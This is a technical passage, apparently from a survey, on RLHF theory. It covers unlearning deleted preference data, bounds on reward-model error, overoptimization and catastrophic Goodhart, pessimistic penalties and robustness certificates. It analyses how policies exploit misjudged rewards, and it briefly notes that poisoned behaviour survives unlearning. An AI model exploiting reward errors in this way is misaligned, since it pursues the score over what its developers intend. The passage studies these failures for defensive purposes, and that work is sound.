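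The proof does not hold if f also takes the old policy as an input, because the certificate covers only r̂_new, not r̂_new together with a policy that learned from the old scores.

### Eight comparisons and one deletion

A constructed example shows how much influence can remain. Annotators compare responses A and B eight times and prefer A six times. If g is the gap between the two scores, the Bradley-Terry fit maximizes

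6·log σ(g) + 2·log σ(−g).

The maximum is at g = ln 3, or about 1.10, where σ(g) equals A's win rate of 6/8. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response half the time, the ideal optimized policy has 3 to 1 odds of giving A, or a probability of 75%.

Four of A's six wins came from one user, who now asks the developer to delete them. Two wins for each response remain, and exact unlearning brings the reward gap to 0. The policy depends on what the developer does next:

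| What the developer does after the deletion | Probability of A at β = 1 | Probability of A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old policy | 75% | 99.998% |
| Reruns optimization from the reference policy | 50% | 50% |
| Fine-tunes the old policy, covering half the distance in log-odds | 63% | 99.6% |
| Optimizes fully, with the old policy as the new KL anchor | 75% | 99.998% |

In the last row, the developer replaces π_ref with the old policy in the KL penalty. The ideal optimized policy is proportional to π_old(y|x)·exp(r̂_new(x,y)/β). Both responses now have the same score, so the exponential factor cancels and the optimized policy equals the old one, however long training runs. The reward model's certificate has ε = δ = 0, but anyone with the policy can tell 75% from 50% with certainty, so the unlearning inequality holds for the policy only with δ = 1.

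Retraining with the old policy as the anchor can be worse than not retraining at all. In general, it gives A log-odds of (g_old + g_new)/β, so the old gap still counts in full and the remaining records count twice. Suppose the user had deleted only one of A's wins, leaving five wins against two. Retraining from the reference policy would give A 71% of the time. With the old policy as the anchor, the odds become 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 to 1, or 88%, further from 71% than the 75% the developer started with. Pipelines that reset the reference policy to the latest checkpoint each round have this problem.

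The deleted data's influence is much harder to remove from a strongly optimized policy. At β = 0.1 the old log-odds are ten times as large as at β = 1, so fine-tuning that moves them 90% of the way to their new value still leaves the policy choosing A 75% of the time.

### When continued training does reach the right policy

With the original reference policy as the anchor, however, J has a single maximizer, the ideal optimized policy, which does not depend on where training starts. A developer who starts from the old policy and trains to that maximum with the unlearned reward model therefore gets the same response probabilities as one who starts afresh.

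In practice, training rarely reaches the optimum. At β = 0.1 the old policy gives B about once in 59,000 responses, so a run that samples 1,000 responses to this prompt has a 1.7% chance of producing B at least once. When every response in a GRPO group is A, the scores are all equal, so only the KL penalty can move the policy back toward the reference policy.

The unique maximizer specifies response probabilities but not weights, so two networks can give the same responses and still have different weights. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) points out that even equal weights are not always enough, because the optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients. If those averages differ, the two models will diverge once training continues.

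Adding noise is a more promising way to reuse an old model. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, study noisy gradient descent that starts from the old model and uses only the remaining records. Each step erases part of the old model's influence. For a smooth, convex loss with an L2 penalty of strength λ, they prove that

4κ·ln(ε_p/ε_d)

steps are enough. Here ε_p is the privacy parameter for records still in the dataset, ε_d is the tighter bound for deleted ones (both use Rényi divergence, a variant of the usual measure), and κ is 1 plus the loss's smoothness constant divided by λ.

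A linear reward layer on a frozen language model, like Cho and Sun's, would satisfy these conditions if the developer added the penalty. With representations of length at most 1 and λ = 0.1, κ is 11, and going from ε_p = 1 to ε_d = 0.1 takes 102 passes over the remaining comparisons, so this is a reasonable way to certify the reward model. The guarantee doesn't directly cover PPO, which trains on responses sampled from a changing policy rather than on a fixed set of records. Chourasia and Shah's version for non-convex losses also assumes a fixed dataset.

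### Other things that keep the deleted influence

Rerunning policy optimization removes the influence of deleted data only if none of the run's inputs depend on that data. By the time a deletion request arrives, copies of the old reward model's outputs may exist in many places.

Synthetic preferences are probably the worst of these. Suppose the old reward model in the example labelled 1,000 further comparisons of A and B by picking the higher score, so that all 1,000 labels favour A. The user's four records determined every one of those labels, since the two scores would have tied without them. If the developer deletes the four records but retrains on the rest, A has 1,002 wins out of 1,004 and the reward gap is 6.2, more than five times the original gap.

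Saved rollouts have a similar effect. If the developer later fine-tunes a fresh model on saved responses from the old policy, that model learns to give A about 75% of the time. A distilled model (the student), which learns to imitate a larger model (the teacher), inherits the deleted data's influence in the same way. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) explains that deleting a record from the teacher's training data means partly retraining the student as well. Its method splits the student into several parts so that only one needs partial retraining.

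A developer may also have picked a checkpoint, or a value of β, because it did well under the old reward model. Rerunning with the same β preserves a choice based on that model, even if no file contains the deleted records. Choosing again with the unlearned reward model fixes this.

Human comparisons collected later are harder to deal with. In pipelines that gather new comparisons as the policy improves, annotators judge responses generated by the old policy. Those annotators haven't asked for anything to be deleted, but they would have seen different responses without the deleted records. Exact unlearning of the whole pipeline would therefore require their judgements of responses they never saw.

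### Requests that depend on what the developer released

Most unlearning proofs assume that deletion requests don't depend on the model's outputs, but people often ask for deletion because of something a model produced. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of Alice, who sees no problem when a language model first comes out. Weeks later, after several updates, the model starts repeating her personal information, and she asks for deletion. Her request is *adaptive*, because it depends on earlier releases.

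A popular unlearning method called SISA splits the records into random groups, trains a separate model on each group and combines their outputs, so a deletion requires retraining only one model. Its guarantee has a correct proof for requests that are not adaptive, but as Cianfarani and Cohen recount, the guarantee fails for adaptive requests.

A small constructed example shows why. A coin toss assigns each of three records to one of two groups. If someone decides in advance to delete the third record, the other two share a group half the time, just as they would after retraining from scratch. But if the released outputs reveal the groups, a requester can always choose a deletion that leaves two records together, because at least two of the three must share a group. After SISA's update, the remaining two share a group every time, whereas retraining from scratch would toss the coins again and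 put them together half the time. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the request is independent of the coin tosses.

Chourasia and Shah show that even perfect retraining can reveal a deleted record. In their example, the database contains either −2, −1 and 2, or −2, 1 and 2, and the model is the sum of the numbers. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. This leaves 2 in the first database and −2 in the second. Someone who sees only the final release, and knows how people tend to react, can work out whether the deleted record was −1 or 1. The same could happen with a policy if its visible preferences led many members of one group to withdraw their comparisons.

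Differential privacy limits this damage because a private release reveals little for people to react to. Chourasia and Shah consider a method that has deletion bound ε_d for fixed requests and is ε_p-private for the remaining records. They prove that its deletion bound is ε_d + p·ε_p when the requester has seen p earlier releases. With ε_d = 0.1, ε_p = 0.5 and four releases, the bound is 2.1. Private reward training therefore also makes later deletions safer, provided each released policy comes from a clean rerun.

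They also prove that a developer can satisfy a certificate for each individual release and still leak a deleted record over many releases, if some hidden internal state still depends on the record. An old policy that the developer keeps in-house as a KL anchor is one such state.

Deleting some people's records can expose the people whose records remain. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show that for certain tasks, if a system perfectly imitates retraining, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by requesting deletions.

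### Exact unlearning in reinforcement learning

*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) gives the first exact unlearning method with proofs for both the deletion and the quality of learning. The method is for systems with a limited number of states and actions, such as a simple recommender, in which each user supplies one episode of interaction. Unlearning is exact if the whole sequence of policies has the same distribution as it would have had if a fixed dummy user had taken the deleted user's place.

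The algorithm learns from running totals of visits, transitions and rewards. It adds noise to these totals and stores them in a binary tree, so that each user affects only a few. When a user leaves, it corrects the affected totals and runs a randomized test of whether the old noisy values can still serve as draws from the corrected distribution. If they pass, it keeps the policies unchanged; otherwise, it retrains from the point of failure.

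A parameter ρ limits how much replacing one user can change the probability of any outcome. After T episodes, the chance of having to retrain is ρ·√(2·log₂ T). With a million episodes and ρ = 0.01, that is about 6%.

The noise that makes deletion easy also slows learning. It adds a term proportional to 1/ρ to the bound on the total reward lost during learning, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that some loss of this form is unavoidable for algorithms with this kind of stability. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The proof also assumes that the time of a deletion request doesn't depend on the algorithm, so it doesn't cover people like Alice.

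Another assumption is that a user's data, as defined, includes how they would have responded to every possible sequence of actions. The definition needs these responses because retraining changes the recommendations that later users would have received, but a log of past interactions doesn't contain them. In RLHF, this matters a great deal for human comparisons collected between rounds, but less for policy optimization, because the unlearned reward model can score whatever the new policy writes.

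The method doesn't extend to language models. It keeps a separate count for every combination of state, action and next state, and a language model has a different state for every partial response. Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave the case of large state spaces open.

For ordinary training, Abdullah X achieves exact deletion in models with billions of parameters by replaying part of the training run. The original run has to log the data order, random seeds and learning rates, and save checkpoints. After a deletion request, the system returns to a checkpoint from before the first deleted record and repeats the training from there, giving the deleted records zero weight. On Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, the result matched a separate reference run bit for bit.

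Replaying training from the first deleted record saves little time unless the deleted records all came late in the run. Deleting one record at a random position requires replaying half the run on average, and deleting 20 requires replaying 95%. Deleting a random 5% of the data from Pythia-2.8B took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. A comparison used to train the reward model affects policy optimization from the first update, so even a perfectly logged PPO run would have to restart from the beginning.

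### Reward unlearning followed by fine-tuning

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that needs much less computation. It looks for the comparisons that led a policy to give unsatisfactory responses, then "unlearns" them from the reward model by running gradient steps in reverse, which makes those comparisons less likely under the model. It then fine-tunes the old policy to score well on the prompts where it had done badly, while a KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one on the other prompts.

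The procedure has no unlearning certificate, and each of its stages can leave a model that differs from the retrained one. The developer cannot tell from the deleted records when to stop reversing gradient steps. In the example with eight comparisons, the correct reward gap is 0. Reversing the average gradient of the four deleted wins with a step size of 1 takes the gap from 1.10 to 0.18 after three steps, −0.27 after four and −1.54 after six. On the other prompts, the penalty by design preserves whatever the old policy had learned, including what it learned from the deleted comparisons.

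Liu, Xu and colleagues aim to improve responses, not to erase data. They reject full retraining partly because it would remove the comparisons' influence everywhere, including on prompts where the comparisons may help. With GPT-4 as the judge, a 2.8-billion-parameter dialogue model trained with PPO beat the supervised fine-tuned model on 67.5% of test prompts before the procedure and 76.5% after it. But a higher win rate isn't evidence of deletion. By the definition that Yoon and colleagues defend, the procedure improves alignment but does not count as unlearning.

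Some indirect evidence suggests that further training leaves much of the old influence in place. Pappu and colleagues found that most examples memorized during fine-tuning remained memorized after reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers poisoned models with planted records and then applied existing unlearning methods to exactly those records, but the harmful behaviour often remained. They also cite work in which a little extra fine-tuning brought back information that a model had apparently forgotten.

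None of this measures how much a deleted comparison still affects an RLHF policy. To measure this effect, a developer could train a small pipeline twice, with and without a planted set of comparisons, then apply the proposed update to the policy trained with them and check how much of the log-odds gap between the two policies it closes. In the eight-comparison example at β = 1, fine-tuning that leaves A at 63% would close half of that gap, and full optimization with the old policy as the anchor would close none of it.

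## Bounds on the reward model's error: uniform bounds carry over, average bounds do not

Privacy and unlearning certificates hold whatever scores the reward model gives. An error bound concerns the scores themselves, so whether it carries over to the policy depends on how optimization uses them. If the learned reward is close to the true reward on every possible response, the optimized policy is nearly as good as the best one available. A bound on the average error doesn't guarantee this, because optimization can raise the probability of a few badly misjudged responses until the policy gives little else.

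### A bound that holds on every response

Suppose that |r̂(x,y) − r(x,y)| ≤ ε for every prompt and response. (Here ε measures reward error and has nothing to do with the privacy parameter.) Write J_r̂ for the regularized objective computed with the learned reward and J_r for the same objective computed with the true one. The KL term is the same in both, so for any policy the two differ by at most ε. Let π* be the ideal optimized policy for r̂, and let π° be the best policy for r. Then

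J_r(π*) ≥ J_r̂(π*) − ε ≥ J_r̂(π°) − ε ≥ J_r(π°) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle one holds because π* maximizes J_r̂. The policy's shortfall is therefore at most 2ε, however small β is. If training stops at some other policy π, the shortfall is at most 2ε + β·KL(π‖π*), where the second term is the amount by which J_r̂(π) falls below its maximum. The same argument shows that best-of-N returns a response whose true reward is within 2ε of the best among the N samples.

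The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose ε = 0.1, response A is worth 0.19, and response B is worth 0. The reward model may score A at 0.09 and B at 0.10, so best-of-N with a large N almost always returns B and loses 0.19.

With a moderate KL penalty, the shortfall is much smaller. By the identity from the first section, it equals β·KL(π*‖π°), and π* is proportional to π°·exp((r̂ − r)/β). That exponent varies by at most 2ε/β across responses, so Hoeffding's lemma limits the KL divergence to (2ε/β)²/8. The shortfall is then at most ε²/(2β), which is 0.005 for ε = 0.1 and β = 1, compared with 0.2 from the general bound. This bound is tighter than the general one whenever β is above ε/4.

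Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes neither policy, so the bound only has to hold after some such constant is added.

### Why nobody can certify such a bound

A uniform bound covers every response, including ones that no policy has ever produced. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences with extreme scores and noted that nobody could search all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Sampling can't establish a uniform bound either. If a tester draws a million responses from the reference policy and finds every score within ε of the truth, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about three in a million of the policy's responses have a larger error. But those errors could be any size, and if the scores are too high, optimization will make those responses more common.

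Even a verifier that could handle every input would need the true reward to compare r̂ with. Nobody has a formula for the true reward of an answer to a professor's email, and human comparisons give only noisy evidence about reward differences, and only for the pairs someone collected.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue more broadly that trained models never exactly satisfy their objective, because a network of limited size can't represent the ideal function, finite data don't determine it, and training stops before reaching the optimum. They conclude that developers can't locate in advance the point at which further optimization starts to do harm. Imperfection alone doesn't establish this, since the 2ε bound keeps the harm small if the error is small everywhere. But developers don't have a value for ε, the uniform bound on the error.

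### An average bound and the density ratio

Developers can measure an average error more easily, at least if they have a trustworthy source of true rewards for a sample of responses. Suppose the average of |r̂ − r| under the reference policy is e. For any other policy π,

E_π|r̂ − r| = Σ π_ref(y|x)·(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))·|r̂(x,y) − r(x,y)| ≤ D·e,

where the sum runs over responses and D is the largest density ratio. A response that the policy gives 50 times as often as before contributes 50 times as much error as before.

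For best-of-N, D is at most N. For the ideal optimized policy, the ratio is exp(r̂(x,y)/β)/Z(x). If the learned rewards for a prompt span a range of width R, Z(x) is at least exp(m/β), where m is the lowest of those rewards, so D is at most exp(R/β). Cho and Sun's bound on how far optimization moves a policy is the same, with R = 2B. If the true rewards also span at most R, the three-step argument above gives a shortfall of at most 2·exp(R/β)·e.

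By the definition used so far, the average bound does carry through, because a developer can compute it from e, β and R. But it quickly becomes useless as β falls. With R = 10, the factor e^(R/β) is 2.7 at β = 10, about 22,000 at β = 1 and about 10^43 at β = 0.1.

A constructed example shows that the damage can be real, not just an artefact of a loose bound. One bad response has probability 0.001 under the reference policy, a learned reward of 10 and a true reward of 0. Every other response has both rewards equal to 1. The average error is only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. At β = 1, Z = 0.001·e^10 + 0.999·e = 24.74, so the trained policy gives the bad response probability 22.03/24.74, or 89%.

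| Policy | Probability of the bad response | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Bound on average error, 0.01·e^(9/β) | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 1.009 | 0.999 | – | 0.01 |
| β = 10 | 0.25% | 1.02 | 0.998 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| β = 3 | 2.0% | 1.18 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| β = 2 | 8.3% | 1.74 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| β = 1 | 89% | 9.01 | 0.11 | 81 | 8.9 |

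As β falls, the learned reward rises from 1 to 9 while the true reward drops from 0.999 to 0.11, which is overoptimization in its simplest form. The bound is nearly exact down to β = 2. At β = 1, the bound on the average error is 81, although no response has an error above 10.

Best-of-N fails more gradually. It returns the bad response whenever that response is among the N samples, which happens 9.5% of the time for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000.

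Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. A sample of 1,000 reference responses has a 37% chance of not containing the bad one, and the reward model misranks only about 0.2% of random pairs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses the term "reward shift" for the general problem, in which developers learn a reward on one distribution of responses and apply it to another as the policy changes. One remedy, discussed in a later section, is to retrain the reward model during optimization.

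*SAGE* (2026) proves a similar bound for tasks where most responses get zero reward. If the responses with positive reward have total probability p under the reference policy, the probability of any set of responses changes by at most (e^(R/β) − 1)·p. Subtracting 1 from every score in the example gives p = 0.001 and R = 9. The bound is then 0.019 at β = 3, which is almost exactly the true change. At β = 1 it is 8.1, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

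### Squared error and coverage

The largest density ratio is a crude measure, because one very rare response can determine it. Measuring the reward model by its squared error allows a bound that uses an average ratio instead. Let s² be the average of (r̂ − r)² under the reference policy, and define the chi-squared divergence as

χ² = E_ref[(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))²] − 1.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

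E_π|r̂ − r| ≤ √((1 + χ²)·s²).

1 + χ² is also the density ratio averaged over the policy's own responses. Suppose a policy gives one response once in a thousand times, the reference gives it once in a million, and the two are otherwise nearly the same. The largest ratio is about 1,000 but the average is only about 2, so a reward model with s = 0.1 has an average error of at most 0.14 on this policy. In the example with the bad response, s² is 0.1 and the average ratio at β = 1 is 793, so the bound is 8.9, which matches the actual error.

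Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this average ratio to measure *coverage*. They take some good policy that a developer would like to match and compute its average density ratio C relative to the reference policy. A small C means that the reference policy already gives good responses fairly often. They prove that coverage limits every method that has only the reference policy and the learned scores to work with. For any such method and any achievable C of at least 16, there are true and learned rewards with squared error s² for which the method falls short of a policy with coverage C or better by at least

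¼·√(C·s²).

With s = 0.1 and C = 400, the loss is 0.5. A better optimizer can't avoid this loss in general, because the scores don't contain the necessary information.

Best-of-N doesn't always reach even this limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound its loss by

R·C/N + √(N·s²).

Drawing more samples shrinks the first term because a good response is more likely to appear, but it increases the second because a badly misjudged response is also more likely to appear. With the best choice of N, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to s^(2/3), and best-of-N provably can't do better in general. Cutting the reward model's error by a factor of 8 therefore cuts this bound by a factor of 4, while an optimal method's bound would fall by a factor of 8. If the good policy's density ratio is small on every response and not just on average, best-of-N with a well-chosen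 N comes within a logarithmic factor of optimal. But choosing N well requires knowing C and s, and the best value may differ from prompt to prompt.

### Pessimism

An optimal method penalizes the policy for the error it might be exploiting. For any β > 0, the bound √((1 + χ²)·s²) is at most (β/2)·(1 + χ²) + s²/(2β), because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. Every policy's true reward therefore satisfies

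E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − (β/2)·χ² − β/2 − s²/(2β).

The last two terms are the same for every policy, so training on the learned reward minus a chi-squared penalty maximizes a guaranteed lower bound on the true reward. Researchers call this pessimism. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this penalty during training and shows that the remaining loss in true reward from overoptimization is of order s²/β. A KL penalty can't provide the same guarantee, because KL can stay small while χ² is very large. In the example at β = 1, the optimized policy has a KL divergence of 5.8 and a χ² of 792.

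Huang and colleagues apply the same penalty without training a policy. The best policy under a chi-squared penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by

max(0, (r̂(x,y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio now grows in proportion to the score and no longer exponentially, so it stays at roughly R/β or less. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples N responses to estimate λ, then goes through a batch of responses and accepts each with probability proportional to this factor. It returns the first one it accepts. For a suitable β, its loss is of order √(C·s²), which matches the lower bound apart from constants, and drawing more samples never pushes performance below the guaranteed level.

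They recommend a β of about √(s²/C). In the example, a policy that gives the harmless responses has C close to 1, so β is about 0.32. The chi-squared policy then gives the bad response 2.9% of the time, and the average true reward is 0.97. But the policy would still give that response only 2.9% of the time if its score of 10 were correct, and would then miss most of the benefit, because the method limits rare high-scoring responses whether or not their scores are right.

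The experiments are encouraging but modest. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and science questions, with Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy and N = 8,192. On GSM8K, with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4%. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism somewhat, because the researchers chose the best β for it but held N fixed for best-of-N.

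### Errors with heavy tails

The e^(R/β) bound requires scores with a limited range, which many reward models don't have. Kwa and colleagues study what a KL penalty can guarantee when the range is unlimited. They write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and the guarantee depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0.

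With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high learned reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. In a constructed example, the error under the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. A policy that raises the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average error by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that instead raises the probability of an error above a million to 0.001% increases the average error by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. The KL divergence shrinks because, as the error threshold rises, the probability needed for the same increase falls faster than the logarithm of the density ratio grows. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), any policy that raised the average error by 15 would have a KL divergence of at least 12.2.

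Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The learned reward can go to infinity while the true reward ends up no higher than the reference policy's. The ideal optimized policy doesn't exist in this case, because Z(x) is infinite for every β.

They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the true reward without limit. This follows mainly from independence. The ideal optimized policy multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β) and by exp((r̂ − r)/β), and if the two factors are independent, the second does not change the distribution of true rewards. Optimizing the flawed reward then produces the same true rewards as optimizing the correct one, as long as Z(x) is finite.

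In practice the errors are probably not independent, and weaker assumptions are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the error averages zero at every level of true reward but varies only among mediocre responses. The responses with the highest learned reward are then mediocre ones with large positive errors, so selecting for high learned reward never yields excellent responses.

To see which case applies, the paper examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for tens of thousands of random or model-written sequences looked mostly light-tailed. An adversarial search also found a high-scoring sequence, but a policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13. These results are reassuring about those two models, but they cover scores rather than errors, and the search explored a tiny part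 of the space of sequences.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of order above 1 when the tails are heavy. At order 2 this divergence is log(1 + χ²), so it is closely related to the pessimistic penalty. In the example with the 1/t³ tail, it rises from 11.5 to 18.4 as the policy moves to rarer and larger errors, while KL falls almost to zero. The paper proves that limiting the Rényi divergence limits the reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. In its experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept the learned reward better aligned with the stand-in for the true reward.

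### What a given amount of preference data can support

None of these bounds gives the number of comparisons a developer needs before optimizing hard. Aouad and colleagues instead ask for the most true reward a policy can gain, given M comparisons and a KL budget of K. In earlier experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that the true reward rises roughly like √K and then levels off or falls, but they did not find a clear law for the effect of M.

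In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the average gain over the reference policy is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Both halves have short proofs. For the KL half, the identity from the first section implies that no policy's regularized objective exceeds β log Z. With normally distributed rewards, the gain is at most β·K + σ²/(2β) for every β, and choosing β = σ/√(2K) gives the bound σ√(2K). For the data half, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons give no information about the rest, so the policy can't do better than picking the best of those 2pM. With normally distributed rewards, the best is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average.

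Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the maximum gain only slightly. With p = 0.01 (a value chosen here for illustration), 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2σ, and ten times as many allow 4.7σ, which is 12% more. With 300,000 comparisons, a KL budget above 8.7 doesn't raise the maximum. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting the KL budget K at about log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

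They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judgement. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward for each M. For the smallest reward model, the fits were as follows:

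| Assumed growth of the peak gain | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

This is strong evidence for slow, logarithmic growth, but much weaker for the square root. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest model slightly better than √(log M) did. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted the two larger models better, and the difference was statistically significant. Reweighting the sampled responses to approximate the ideal optimized policy gave almost the same results as best-of-N.

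A developer can't use this law as a guarantee, because it sets an upper limit on how much a policy can gain but no minimum for a particular reward model. The experiment also used the true reward to find each peak, which a developer can't do.

The outlook is worse for very capable systems in a related model from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The paper gives a lower bound on how many bits of information about the true reward a learned reward must contain before an agent can safely maximize it without a KL penalty. The bound is a KL term divided by the largest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, the safety threshold is 0.5, and optimizing an arbitrary reward would yield about 0.01. The learned reward then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, and each comparison label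 supplies at most one bit.

The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, whereas a reward model is meant to generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but they still assume that the groups are independent. They also prove that, under a mild condition, some learned reward with very little information can still improve on the starting policy if a KL penalty keeps optimization weak enough. This agrees with Aouad and colleagues' advice to match the KL budget to the data.

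### When the more accurate reward model is the worse teacher

The 2ε bound applies to the ideal optimized policy, and real training adds the gap β·KL(π‖π*). How fast that gap closes depends on the variance of the learned scores over the policy's own responses, which error bounds don't measure. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this reward variance.

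If a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the policy gives A with probability q, then the gradient of the average score with respect to A's log-odds is q(1 − q) times the score gap between A and B. The reward variance is q(1 − q) times the gap squared. A reward model that scores the better response 0.001 higher ranks the pair correctly, but its gradient is a thousandth as large as it would be with a gap of 1. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least of order (reward variance)^(−1/3). Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold.

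Accuracy here means the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, the measure most benchmarks report. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly when trained with a perfectly accurate reward model, and quickly when trained with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response far above all the others. Training then quickly makes that response common, however badly the model ranks the rest. The proof uses exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response.

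They tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models whose scores they had put on a common scale. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on responses from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the starting policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
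| Learned from other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with its gaps compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed version of the true reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward, whose error is zero by definition. Across the reward models, the true reward's increase after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation means little, because there were only a handful of reward models and one was designed to be accurate but slow. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

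The advantage of an inaccurate reward model is temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell, which is consistent with overoptimization. Best-of-N uses only the reward model's ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and found that the best reward model depended on the language model.

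## Robustness certificates: small changes to inputs, parameters or training data

A robustness certificate compares the learned reward before and after a small change to something the score depends on. It doesn't require the true reward, so it is much easier to obtain than an error bound, but a score can be certified as robust and still be wrong.

To certify a reward model against small changes to its inputs or parameters, developers can use a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the score changes as the input or weights change, or randomized smoothing, which uses the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input or weights. For changes to the training data, they need a proof that the training procedure is stable, meaning that changing a few records has a limited effect on the resulting model.

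### From a reworded prompt to the policy's odds

Suppose that rewording a prompt from x to x′ changes the score of every response by at most d. For the ideal optimized policy, Z(x) cancels when we compare two responses, so

log(π*(A|x)/π*(B|x)) = log(π_ref(A|x)/π_ref(B|x)) + (r̂(x,A) − r̂(x,B))/β.

At worst, the rewording raises one score by d and lowers the other by d, which moves the gap by 2d. The policy's log-odds therefore move by at most 2d/β, plus however far the reference policy's own log-odds move. With d = 0.1 and a reference policy that doesn't react to the rewording, the bound depends on β as follows:

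| β | 2d/β | Largest factor by which the odds can change | Highest new probability of a response that had 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.49 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 55 | 98% |

At β = 0.05, a certificate that sounds strict allows a rewording to turn an even split into near certainty. The certificate is still useful for rare events, because the same factor limits how much the odds of any set of responses can change. If harmful responses have a total probability of 0.01% under one wording, they have at most about 0.5% under the other.

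Without a penalty, no such bound exists. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that in general sequential decision problems, the best achievable value changes smoothly with the reward, but the optimal policy can jump when two actions are tied or nearly tied. If action A scores 0.001 higher than B, lowering A's score by 0.0006 and raising B's by the same amount makes the optimal policy switch entirely from A to B, although its reward hardly changes. Xu proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, removes these jumps. The KL penalty does the same here, but its limit on the policy's movement is proportional to 1/β, so when β is small, a small change in reward can still change the policy a lot.

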